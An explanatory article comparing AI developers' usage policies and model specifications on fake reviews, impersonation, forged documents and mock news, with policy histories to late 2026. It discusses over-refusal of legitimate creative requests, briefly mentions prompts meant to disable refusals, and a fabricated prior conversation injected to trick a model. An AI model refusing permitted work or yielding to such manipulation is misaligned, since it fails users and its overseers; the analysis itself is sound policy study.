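# How AI developers' usage policies and model specifications treat realistic fabricated content

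## What counts as realistic fabricated content and which documents govern it

Realistic fabricated content is invented text, images, audio or video that a reasonable person could take for a genuine review, statement, document or news report. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can produce it on request. Much of it is harmless, such as documents made up for novels, films and lessons, but some is used for fraud. The companies that build the models publish rules about what people may do with them, and some also publish a description of how the model should respond. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which develops the Llama models, all have usage rules, but they word them quite differently.

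A novelist writing a thriller in which a bank freezes a widow's account might want the bank's letter to print in her book, complete with a reference number, an apology and a telephone number. A fraudster might want the same letter to post to real account holders, with a telephone number that he answers himself. If both type the same request, a model that complies will give both the same text, and nothing in the wording will mark the novelist's copy as fiction. The difference lies in who will read the letter, what they will believe about it and what the sender hopes to get from them, all of which comes after the model has finished writing.

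OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts tied to online fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which had used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), a Reuters report, describes later cases in which people posed as real attorneys and US law enforcement to target fraud victims.

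### Four kinds of content

A fake review is a review or testimonial in the voice of a customer who does not exist or never bought the product. It is one kind of fake engagement, which also includes comments and followers that falsely appear to come from ordinary members of the public. Impersonation means presenting content as coming from a real person or organisation that did not produce or authorise it. A fabricated document is an invented paper that works only if someone accepts it as a record, such as an identity card, a payslip or a receipt. Mock news is an article or broadcast, styled as journalism, about an event that never happened.

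These kinds overlap. The bank letter is a fabricated document, and also an impersonation if it carries a real bank's name. An invented story under a real newspaper's masthead is both mock news and impersonation. The overlap matters because a developer may attach conditions to one prohibition but not another, so the same letter looks permissible under the first and forbidden under the second.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names all four. It bans fake reviews, fake media outlets and impersonations of real people and organisations when users create them "in order to mislead people about their origin or attribution". A separate section on fraud bans making, buying or selling falsified documents, including "financial or employment records", and has no such "in order to" clause. A bank statement is plainly a financial record and a bank letter arguably is, so on a literal reading the document rule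 is more likely than the impersonation rule to cover the novelist's request. The word "falsified" probably exempts her, since it suggests a document meant to pass as real, but that is an inference.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit any use for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", the same phrase used in its *Usage policies* (2025). The impersonation clause in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) mentions only "an individual (living or dead)". A fraudulent letter in a bank's name therefore falls outside that clause, but it violates another on "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". None of these policies mentions customer reviews, forged papers or invented news, so anyone judging such a request has to apply the general terms. Broad wording leaves fewer loopholes for fraudsters but gives honest users much less guidance.

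### Rules for people and rules for models

A usage policy sets rules for people and binds them by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are an agreement between the company and the individual user, and they incorporate its Usage Policy, which Anthropic also calls the Acceptable Use Policy. Anthropic may enforce the policy by warning users or by throttling, suspending or terminating their access, and OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access to its systems.

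A model specification is a published document that describes how the developer wants the model to behave. After its opening pages, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of "direct instructions to the model" and separate blocks of commentary. Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution, a set of behavioural principles that the company uses to train Claude, according to *SpecEval* (2025). Users cannot breach a specification, and if the model departs from it, the developer is at fault. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it treats training which teaches contrary behaviour as "a serious bug". The same essay explains that the Spec covers the model, while the usage policies set out how people should use ChatGPT and the API (the interface through which developers build the model into their own software).

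The two documents govern different things, so a request can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose the fraudster claims to be a novelist. The model sees only the conversation, and OpenAI concedes that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. The model may write the letter and still follow its specification, but the fraudster has broken the usage policy, at the latest when he posts the letter. Translation is an even clearer case. A model has no reason to refuse to translate three polite sentences about a late payment, yet the banned scam networks used ChatGPT for translation, among other things.

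A cautious model may also refuse the genuine novelist, or an automatic filter may stop her letter halfway through, even though the policies allow it. Anthropic says that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". But OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards", Google forbids manipulating a model into contravening its policies, and Anthropic forbids intentionally bypassing its guardrails without authorisation. Explaining the scene or changing the bank's name to an invented one is ordinary use, but pasting in a prompt designed to disable the model's refusals could put her in breach, even though she was entitled to the letter.

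A model's answer is also weak evidence of what its specification contains. OpenAI writes the Spec to run up to about three months ahead of current behaviour, and admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval*, a study that tests models against their developers' published guidelines, also points to significant gaps between those guidelines and the models' behaviour. Readers therefore cannot conclude from a refusal that the letter is forbidden, or from a convincing letter that the user may send it.

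### The documents in force in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their usage policies in autumn 2026. OpenAI's new policy took effect on 20 November, according to *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026). Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and gathers the rules on fake personas, fake outlets and similar deception into one new section. Google last modified its policy in December 2024, and that version was still current in August 2026.

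Meta has no single counterpart, and which document applies depends on how a person reaches the model. For the AI features in Meta's apps, the main contract is Meta's AI Terms of Service, which Meta (2025) names as the parent document of supplementary terms on verifying users' photos. The newsletter Somantix Ledger reports that Meta has since split these terms into four regional versions, so users in Brazil and Britain may have different terms. Developers who build on Meta's hosted models come under the Meta Model API Terms of Service, which ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such documents, dates to July 2026 with an update in August. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4, an open-weight model, meaning that people can download its parameters and run it outside Meta's control.

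| Developer | Document and date | Whom it binds | Published model specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies, effective 20 November 2026 | App users and API developers | Yes, the Model Spec; latest recorded update 18 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Usage Policy, effective 12 November 2026 | App users, API developers, cloud customers, and end users of products built on Claude | Yes, the constitution |
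| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, last modified 17 December 2024 | Users of the Google products and services that refer to it | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, apps | Meta's AI Terms of Service, date unconfirmed | App users | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, API | Meta Model API Terms of Service, updated 5 August 2026 | API developers, in a limited preview | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy, date unconfirmed | Anyone who accesses or uses the model, including people who download the weights | Unconfirmed |

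The date for the Model Spec comes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The August revision mainly covered teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits.

It is unconfirmed whether Google or Meta publishes a document comparable to the Model Spec. Meta does have guidelines for its chatbots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* covers a set that a company spokesman said Meta was revising, after reporters asked about passages on conversations with children. Such guidelines may shape the model's answers as much as a published specification does, but the novelist cannot consult them to see how the model should have handled her letter.

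The column on who is bound leaves out some differences in reach. Anthropic's policy reaches furthest, covering anyone who submits inputs, even through another company's product. If a developer builds a letter-writing tool on Claude, the policy binds both the developer and the tool's customers, who may never have visited Anthropic's site. OpenAI's rules apply to the use of "OpenAI services". Its *Terms of Use* (2026) form the underlying contract for individuals, with separate business terms for the API and for ChatGPT Enterprise. The word "services" doesn't fit downloaded models well, and OpenAI has released two of those, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. For anyone running them at home, the licence that came with the files is the document to check. The same is true of Meta's models other than Llama 4, because the Meta policy covered here is specific to Llama 4.

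The published rules may not apply to every customer in the same way. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to particular restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

### Intent, disclosure and consent

Most cases depend on whether the user means to deceive anyone, whether the audience can tell the content is invented, and whether the person imitated has agreed to it.

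Some policies use short phrases to limit a prohibition to uses meant to mislead. Google does this most. Four of the five items in its section on misleading activities end with "in order to deceive", and the fifth covers frauds and scams, which are deceptive by definition. Anthropic's rule on fake personas and reviews has a similar condition. OpenAI's list has none, and readers could fairly disagree about what it prohibits. It includes the word "impersonation" without qualification, which suggests a flat ban. But the sentence introducing the list is about using the services "to manipulate or deceive people", among other harms, and on that reading the ban does not cover a comedian's impression of a prime minister. The second reading is more sensible, though the text does not require it.

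Developers cannot observe intent, so they have to infer it from the context of a request. A request for two hundred bank letters, each with a different name and a real postal address, looks more like a mailing than a request for one letter to use in a novel. Naming a real bank can also suggest fraud, since a fraudster needs a bank that his victims use and a novelist can usually invent one.

Disclosure means telling the audience that the content is fabricated. Under Google's clause, impersonating someone is a breach only if it is both "without explicit disclosure" and intended to deceive. Anthropic allows parody, satire and fiction if the user clearly discloses them as such. When the novelist tells the model that the letter is for a book, this doesn't inform her readers, who learn it from the cover and the story around the letter. The fraudster can tell the model the same thing and still deceive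 his victims. Content can also be separated from its disclosure, for instance when somebody photographs the page and posts the letter without the novel.

Consent protects the person imitated. OpenAI prohibits using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The ban applies only when both conditions are met, so an obvious cartoon of an unwilling celebrity would seem to be allowed because nobody would take it for a photograph. An audience can still be misled when the person imitated has consented. An actor might license a clone of her voice and let a company use it to praise a mattress she has never slept on. The testimonial would still be a fake review and would mislead buyers. The likeness clause fits organisations badly because a bank, for example, has no face or voice to copy. Its consent still matters,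 because a letter it has authorised does not impersonate it.

The fraudster fails all three tests. The novelist doesn't intend to deceive, her readers know they are reading a novel, and if she invents the bank, she needs nobody's permission. Cases are harder when the tests give conflicting answers. A company's security team might ask for a fake bank letter to send to its own staff, to see who falls for it. The team does intend to deceive, though only briefly, and it cannot disclose the exercise in advance without ruining it. The employer has agreed, but the staff and the bank have not. Anthropic permits authorised security testing in its section on computer systems, but it bans generating content for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) in its section on fraud, which includes no such permission. A reasonable reviewer would probably allow the exercise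 because nobody is being defrauded, but would have to go beyond the literal text to do so.

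## How the usage policies have been rewritten since 2023

The novelist's request for a bank letter should be judged by the policy in effect on the day she made it, which may not be the latest one announced. If she asked Claude on 20 October 2026, the September 2025 policy applied, because the replacement Anthropic published on 8 October did not take effect until 12 November. Anthropic's other major rewrites took effect 27 days after publication in 2024 and 31 days after in 2025.

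For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a request falls under the latest version of the usage policy dated on or before the day it is made. Meta's rules for downloadable models depend on the model instead.

| Developer | Date of the text | Form or main change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | Itemised list of disallowed uses |
| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | Rewrite |
| OpenAI | 29 January 2025 | Further change |
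| OpenAI | 29 October 2025 | Single set of rules |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Current policy |
| Anthropic | 15 September 2023 | Seven types of prohibited content, plus separate prohibitions for businesses |
| Anthropic | 6 June 2024 | Twelve sections of prohibitions for all users |
| Anthropic | 26 June 2024 | Probably the same rules, with a new paragraph on government customers |
| Anthropic | 15 September 2025 | Fourteen sections, with narrower limits on political content |
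| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Current policy: fifteen sections, including a new one on deceptive campaigns |
| Google | 14 March 2023 | Earlier policy |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | Revision that introduced exceptions |
| Meta, Llama | Varies by model | Acceptable use policies from Llama 2 to Llama 4 |
| Meta, API | July 2026, updated 5 August 2026 | Terms for developers who use Meta's hosted models |
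| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI began with an itemised list in 2023 and has moved towards broader wording. It rewrote the policy in January 2024, changed it again a year later and adopted a single set of rules across its products in October 2025. Before then, the rules may have differed between products, so those that applied to a particular request may depend on which product the person was using. The November 2026 policy replaced the single set but kept its wording on deceit and impersonation.

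Google has changed its policy far less often. It said its December 2024 text added no new policies, though the text introduced exceptions. This is consistent if "new policies" means new prohibitions. But the exceptions still change the result for requests that fit them, so a request allowed today may have been prohibited in 2023.

Meta published acceptable use policies for successive Llama models. A person can keep a downloaded model for years, and a newer policy written for a different model does not obviously apply to the old copy, so someone still running Llama 2 should look for the Llama 2 policy. Meta's 2026 models belong to the Muse family, which includes an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Meta's API terms don't cover someone who runs Glimmer on their own computer, because they aren't using the API. It is unconfirmed what rules on deceptive content came with the download.

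### How Anthropic scattered its rules on deception

Anthropic moved the same few rules around in its usage policies over three years. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) sorted prohibitions by type of content, under headings such as "Abusive or fraudulent content" and "Sexually explicit content". Most of the rules on fabricated material were under "Deceptive or misleading content", which covered misleading comments and reviews, disinformation campaigns, passing off the model's output as a human's, and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which usually means groups of accounts that hide their connection to each other. The list was loose and also included pyramid schemes and tracking people without their consent, but the rules relevant to a scheme with invented customers and a fake newspaper were all in one place.

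A second list in the 2023 policy, which applied only to businesses, banned political campaigning and lobbying, among other uses. A third part required businesses giving legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review it.

Anthropic announced in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that it was merging its consumer and business prohibitions into one set of "Universal Usage Standards" to make clear that certain rules applied to everyone. It also dropped the word "Acceptable" from the policy's name.

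The new text, in force from 6 June 2024, replaced the content headings with twelve commands that each began "Do Not". Anthropic also split the rules on deception among four sections: pretending to be human went under privacy and identity, fake personas under misinformation, fake reviews under fraud, and campaigns that spread false information to discredit people or institutions under elections. Anthropic said in its announcement that the aim was clarity, and it probably achieved that for the rules on who was bound. The announcement did not mention that the rules had become less clear for the person with the fake newspaper, who now had four sections to read.

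The merger also made the ban on political campaigning clearly apply to all users. In 2023 the ban was in the list for businesses, so a volunteer who wanted help with a truthful leaflet for a council candidate could argue that it did not apply to her. From June 2024, no user could "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", even with honest material.

Anthropic has archived two slightly different policies that are both headed 6 June 2024. Only one includes the paragraph about tailoring restrictions for government customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, lists a version effective 26 June 2024. The copy with the extra paragraph is probably that version under the wrong date. The prohibitions on fabricated content are the same in both.

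### Narrower political limits, and a new section on deception

Anthropic next rewrote the policy in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had told the company the blanket political ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic replaced the ban with narrower prohibitions on uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted particular voters. From 15 September 2025, the policy allowed the council candidate's volunteer to have her leaflet written. Most of the announcement covered other matters, such as hacking, law enforcement and which high-risk uses needed human review. It did not discuss fake reviews or forged papers.

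Fabricated content was one of the main reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic said in October that it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It said its policy already prohibited this, but the restrictions were "scattered across our elections, fraud, privacy, and disinformation sections". The 2024 rewrite had put them in those four sections, though "misinformation" has since become "disinformation". The 2026 section restores something like the single list of 2023, in much greater detail.

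Under the heading "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", Anthropic prohibits fake personas, outlets and reviews, as well as hiding who paid for a message meant to influence public opinion. It also prohibits spreading material through supposedly independent websites to conceal that it all comes from one source. Another rule prohibits filling the web with pages of disguised origin so that search engines and chatbots will repeat their claims. For example, a mattress seller might publish twenty apparently unrelated sites praising his mattress so that chatbots will recommend it.

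Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* notes that the September 2025 policy didn't mention search engines or AI answers, and that Anthropic's post announcing the new section doesn't mention search engines either. Google already treats attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search results as spam, under a separate policy for websites. Google can demote or remove the mattress sites in its results, and Anthropic can stop the seller from using Claude to write more.

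The new section brings together only some of the rules. A user who wants to imitate a real newspaper still has to check the disinformation section as well and, if the story concerns an election, the section on democratic processes. Each section sets slightly different conditions.

### Have the rules become looser?

Anthropic has clearly loosened its rules on political content. It lifted its ban on ordinary campaigning in 2025 and its ban on personalised voter targeting in 2026. According to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), the targeting ban might have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, which tell voters how to correct a mistake on a ballot they have returned. Business Today reports that deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data remain prohibited. For example, a campaign volunteer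 may now tailor a leaflet to first-time voters but may not add an invented endorsement from the local paper.

Anthropic's removal of automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses is harder to assess. The 2024 policy listed "media or professional journalistic content" alongside areas such as medicine and insurance, covering anyone who automatically generated and published content. Rijo describes the old listing as a requirement for human review and disclosure of AI use. If that is right, removing it was a large concession to publishers. The practical effect may have been smaller, because the 2024 text required expert review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. For other content, Anthropic "strongly encouraged" review.

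A website that published automated football reports could have argued that it neither advised anyone nor made decisions about anyone. The text is not entirely clear on this, because it also refers to content supplied to the general public. Either way, the change did not make mock news permissible, because the review rule was a safeguard for honest publishers and an editor's approval would not have made a deceptive story acceptable. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic did not explain in its post why it removed publishing from the list.

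Anthropic also dropped a phrase, in the policy since 2023, that banned presenting the model's results as "human-generated". On this point the current policy does look looser. The old wording would probably have barred a shop owner from signing her name to a product description that Claude wrote, and it is hard to find a current rule that clearly does. The policy still bans submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", but that rule shares a line with plagiarism and seems to be aimed at students and employees. The policy also still forbids making people believe that they are talking to a human when they aren't.

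The rules against fraud have moved in the other direction. In 2023 Anthropic prohibited generating content for "fraudulent activities, scams, phishing, or malware". In 2024 it limited the rule to content that could "result in direct financial or psychological harm". By November 2026 it had removed that limit and extended the rule to anyone who uses Claude to "undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" fraud. The man with the bank letters would have broken all three versions. If he had written the letter himself and used Claude only to sort a stolen list of account holders by age, he could have argued under the 2023 and 2024 wording that Claude generated no fraudulent content. Anthropic would then have had to rely on another rule, such as the one on illegal activity. The 2026 wording covers this use directly.

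Other, smaller changes go in the same direction. The 2024 misinformation rule applied to people who "create and disseminate" misleading information, which on a literal reading required both, while the current rule uses "or". The current policy also has a separate prohibition on falsified documents, which the 2023 and 2024 policies lacked. Anthropic now reserves the right to respond if it suspects a violation, whereas in 2023 it had to discover one and in 2024 to learn of one. Warnings, which Rijo counts among the new, milder responses, were absent from the 2025 text but present in the 2023 policy.

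Together, these changes make Anthropic's policy looser about subjects and stricter about deception. Rijo, writing from a marketing perspective, similarly finds that the policy "says more about deception and less about specific business models". There is less evidence about the other developers. Google's exceptions loosened its policy somewhat, at least as written. OpenAI's rules could look looser than they are, because the current policy uses broader wording and no longer names some items on the 2023 list.

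If an item is missing from a newer policy, that does not show that the developer now allows the practice. OpenAI's general ban on deceit still covers a review from an invented customer posted to win sales. Anthropic's policies from 2023, 2024 and 2026 each introduce the prohibited acts with the words "This includes", so the acts are examples of what the heading forbids, and removing one does not lift the general ban.

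An enforcement case from 2026 shows that users can lose access even when the policy doesn't mention their particular use. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic found around 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets and were all linked to an advertising agency based in France. The agency had used Claude to write articles designed to raise the sites' standing with search engines. The network published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages, though most attracted few readers. Anthropic reported in September that it had removed the account and banned the organisation. The 2025 policy, which was still in force at that time, didn't mention search engines. However, the agency had also broken older rules by disguising the sites as independent news outlets, so the case doesn't prove that search manipulation alone would have led to a ban in 2025.

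Developers sometimes drop a prohibition because they want to allow something it banned. Anthropic's political ban is the clearest case, since the company publicly explained which uses it meant to allow. Without such an explanation, it is safer to check whether a general rule still covers the practice, and to treat the deletion as permission only if none does.

### From types of content to descriptions of conduct

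Anthropic's usage policy already described forbidden acts in 2023, although its headings were nouns, such as "Deceptive or misleading content". One of the items under those headings was running a disinformation campaign, which takes more than a single piece of text. Since 2024 the headings have been commands, which makes the shift from listing forbidden content to describing forbidden conduct seem larger than it was.

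The individual rules show what changed better than the headings do. In 2024 Anthropic told users not to "generate deceptive or misleading digital content such as fake reviews, comments, or media". The current policy instead prohibits misleading people about who is speaking or how widely a view is held, and mentions fake reviews in brackets as one way of doing so. Anthropic has also prohibited building tools for deceptive campaigns and offering such campaigns for sale. A programmer could break the rule on tools by using Claude to write software that registers and manages hundreds of fake accounts, even if neither the programmer nor Claude wrote anything false.

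Anthropic's rules on business practices have changed in a similar way. The 2024 policy named multi-level marketing, payday loans and title loans (loans secured on the borrower's car). The current policy prohibits deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, with pyramid schemes and predatory lending as examples, and a new paragraph states that the policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". A payday lender can now use Claude to write its letters, provided neither the letters nor the loans exploit their recipients.

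The policies have probably changed partly because the models can do more. When a chatbot could only return text, a developer could cover most misuse by describing the prohibited text. Anthropic writes that Claude has since "taken on longer, more independent work", and that the 2026 policy adds examples to show how the rules apply to its new capabilities. A model that can open accounts, publish pages and answer comments may do most of its harm through those actions, which a list of forbidden texts would not cover.

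Anthropic has not moved entirely to conduct-based rules, though. Its rule on falsified documents, one of the more recent additions, is still a list of things, including fake IDs, licences and currency. Lists work well for these objects because almost anyone who wants a convincing fake passport intends to use it. Google also uses conduct-based drafting, as its intent conditions show. OpenAI's list has changed in a different way, since "deceit" and "fraud" name conduct but describe very little of it.

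A novelist who asks for a realistic letter is better off under rules about conduct than under rules about content, because the letter's realism alone doesn't count against her. But her request is harder to judge under conduct rules, since the chat may not show whether the letter is part of a campaign.

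## What model specifications tell the model to do when asked

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions to determine which the model should follow when two conflict. Anthropic's constitution leaves more to judgement and has Claude weigh a text's likely harm against its benefits. Both documents support writing the novelist's bank letter, but both give the model reasons to stop if the request includes a real customer's name and a payment link.

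### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, replacing the August revision after little more than ten weeks. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's notices, lists no later update up to 24 November. The new text has a different structure, but the blogger thezvi compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 version explains this hierarchy in detail and gives every instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

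| Level | Who sets the instruction | What can override it | Example for a bank letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing | Do not help anyone break the law |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or a system message | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages | Take more care with teenage users |
| Developer | The company building a product on the model, or a default in the Spec | Root and system rules; developers can also change the defaults | Write letters only in this bank's house style |
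| User | The person typing, or a default in the Spec | Any higher level; users can also change the defaults | Write a letter about a frozen account |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default in the Spec | Any request, even by implication | Keep the tone friendly |

At the last two levels, a user must explicitly override a user-level default, but context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. By the same reasoning, a request for a realistic bank letter overrides any tendency to sound warm and chatty, because real bank letters rarely do.

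Root rules are mostly prohibitions. In 2025 OpenAI said they covered behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, physically harm people, break laws or undermine the ranking itself. According to thezvi, the 2026 version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking laws. The last two concerns could both apply to a letter that includes a real customer's details.

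A developer cannot waive a root rule. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and may output any book in full. When a user asks for the full text of a children's story, the model should refuse because the developer could not waive the rule on creators' rights. A developer who wrote "you may forge any document" would presumably fail in the same way. Even a "safety testing mode" declared in a system message does not make prohibited content permissible.

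Users also cannot argue the model out of a root rule. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-ranking messages affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles, even if those messages contain commands, moral appeals, clever reasoning or an invitation to play a character. The novelist's explanation still helps the model work out what she is asking for, but it does not change what the rule forbids.

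Some text has no authority, including quoted passages, web search results and the model's own earlier messages. A developer can send the model a made-up conversation in which it appears to have already agreed to write the fraudster's letter. The model should not treat that invented agreement as an instruction.

### The passages that bear on invented content

OpenAI's worked examples of conflicting instructions include algebra homework, a shop's competitors and a car offered for a dollar. None involves a fake review, an impersonation, a forged record or mock news, so readers have to infer how the model should handle those from more general passages. The most helpful passage for a novelist is headed "Assume best intentions".

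In its model specification, OpenAI tells the model to assume that a user has the goals of an average, reasonable person, to interpret requests with positive intent and to avoid trivial clarifying questions. The model should "never refuse a request unless required to do so by the chain of command". OpenAI's example is a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should help with without moralising. A letter about a frozen account is much less objectionable than that. However, contrary evidence and higher-ranking instructions override the default assumption of good intent.

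OpenAI labels the section on good intentions as root, the same level as the rules on lawbreaking, and says that when two root principles conflict the model should default to inaction. Read literally, this could require the model to refuse any request that looks innocent but is potentially criminal, which describes most requests for fabricated documents. A more sensible reading is that the model first assumes good intent to interpret an unclear request, then checks that interpretation against the prohibitions. The two principles would then rarely conflict. In an earlier post, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi warned that the February 2025 version was exposed to "nasty conflicts" between rules at the same level. The inaction rule settles such conflicts, but it does so by having the model refuse a novelist's legitimate request.

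The rule most likely to stop the fraudster concerns illicit behaviour. Under the February 2025 version, the model should refuse to help with an illicit act, and if a user reveals an illicit aim partway through a chat, it should treat later requests with more suspicion. It should therefore be warier of a request for a bank letter if the same man has already asked how to get pensioners to click on a link. In a very long chat, however, ChatGPT may drop older messages to make room for new ones, and the user may not notice. The model could then no longer have the fraudster's revealing question or the novelist's explanation, so it makes sense for her to mention the book again when she asks for a second letter.

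Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the current honesty principle as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An invented letter makes no claim about any of these, so the model is not lying when it writes one. It would be lying, however, if it made up the wording and told the novelist that her letter reproduced a real bank's standard text.

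Mock news is closer to what the honesty rules cover, and OpenAI's August 2026 guidance on false premises may also apply. If someone asks for a report on the mayor's arrest yesterday and there was no arrest, the model should probably point that out. A playwright who asks for a report of an invented mayor's arrest has not asserted anything false, so the model has nothing to correct.

OpenAI also has a rule against political manipulation, and its "red-line" principles commit it to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses the user would like it. A resident could therefore ask for ordinary persuasion, such as a one-sided speech against a bus lane. If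 she asked for three hundred objections from invented neighbours, each playing on the fears of a different street, that would be both targeted and scaled manipulation.

More rules apply when the model can act as well as write. OpenAI's October 2025 version lists sending emails among the side effects that a model should minimise, and prohibits "high-risk activities", including deception, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. According to a post by thezvi, the 2026 version moves the control of side effects from root to user level, so users can explicitly override it. The post says the new version also tells the model not to get round restrictions by delegating, so a model that may not send fraudulent letters itself may not have another program send them.

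### What changed between the versions

| Version | Main changes that affect invented content |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First draft, divided into objectives, rules and defaults; a broad rule against illegal activity |
| February 2025 | Ranked levels with "platform" at the top; separate rules on illicit behaviour and political manipulation |
| September 2025 | "Platform" renamed "root" and placed above "system"; "safe completion" replaces the earlier refusal style; new rules for agents |
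| October 2025 | Clearer treatment of tool outputs; more guidance on mental health |
| August 2026 | Clearer treatment of false premises |
| October 2026 | Five core values; new guidance on context; most style rules removed |

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec had a simple rule on crime, which *Introducing the Model Spec* gives as "The model should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity." Later versions separate what the model does itself from what it helps other people do. This distinction suits fabricated content because writing a fake bank letter is rarely a crime, while sending it to someone often is.

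OpenAI's Model Spec also came to give more prominence to assuming good intent. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 draft, lists it first among the default behaviours. OpenAI then promised in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that people could "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. By October 2025, assuming good intent had its own root-level section. On paper, the trend up to then favoured users such as novelists.

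She also benefits from the move to safe completion. Under the older approach, a model tended to decline a whole request if one part of it was a problem. In its note on the September 2025 update, OpenAI said the change should make responses around safety boundaries "more helpful and transparent". A model that will not insert a working payment link can still write the rest of the letter and explain what it left out.

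It is less clear whether the 2026 version makes the model more cautious about documents in general or simply restates what the older rules on illicit behaviour already implied. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The recipient of a bank letter is one of those people, even though she never takes part in the chat.

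The new examples may not help much. thezvi complains that many have "overdetermined answers" and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. In one, the model is ordering pad thai for someone who has mentioned a severe peanut allergy, and almost everyone would agree that it should check first. An equally easy example about documents would be a request from someone who says he plans to commit fraud. A request for a letter from a named bank, with no explanation, would be more useful.

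### Sincere assertions and commissioned text in Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution to replace an earlier list of principles. Whether the company has revised it since is unconfirmed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* presents OpenAI's October update as echoing Anthropic's approach, but thezvi thinks the two approaches have, if anything, grown further apart, with OpenAI still writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. For fabricated content, the difference is clearest in how Anthropic handles honesty.

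Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie to the people it talks to, but this standard covers only sincere assertions, which are statements Claude itself puts forward as true. Claude would breach it by making up an answer when a user asks whether banks can freeze an account without notice. Writing a letter for a novelist that says a character's account is frozen would not breach it, because Claude isn't claiming that the letter is true. Anthropic treats persuasive essays, brainstorming and role-play set up by the user the same way.

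Anthropic has Claude judge text it is asked to write by the likely harm, because honesty is no help in telling good requests from bad ones. A letter in a novel and a fraudster's letter are both untrue, and Claude sincerely asserts neither, but the fraudster's is likely to cost somebody her savings. If the honesty standard applied to every sentence Claude produced, Claude could not write a villain's dialogue or one side of a school debate, and if no standard applied, it could freely write scam letters.

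The constitution lists considerations for that judgement, including how probable the harm is given the plausible reasons for a request, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented. Claude should also consider how much its help adds to what is freely available and whether the conversation shows signs of bad intent. One of the constitution's examples is close to the novelist's case. When somebody wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude has to balance the value of the creative work against the chance that someone could use the information to do harm.

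Anthropic also warns against too much caution, so Claude needs a reason to refuse a request as well as to comply with one. The failures it lists include refusing a reasonable request by citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent on thin evidence and refusing to engage with fiction.

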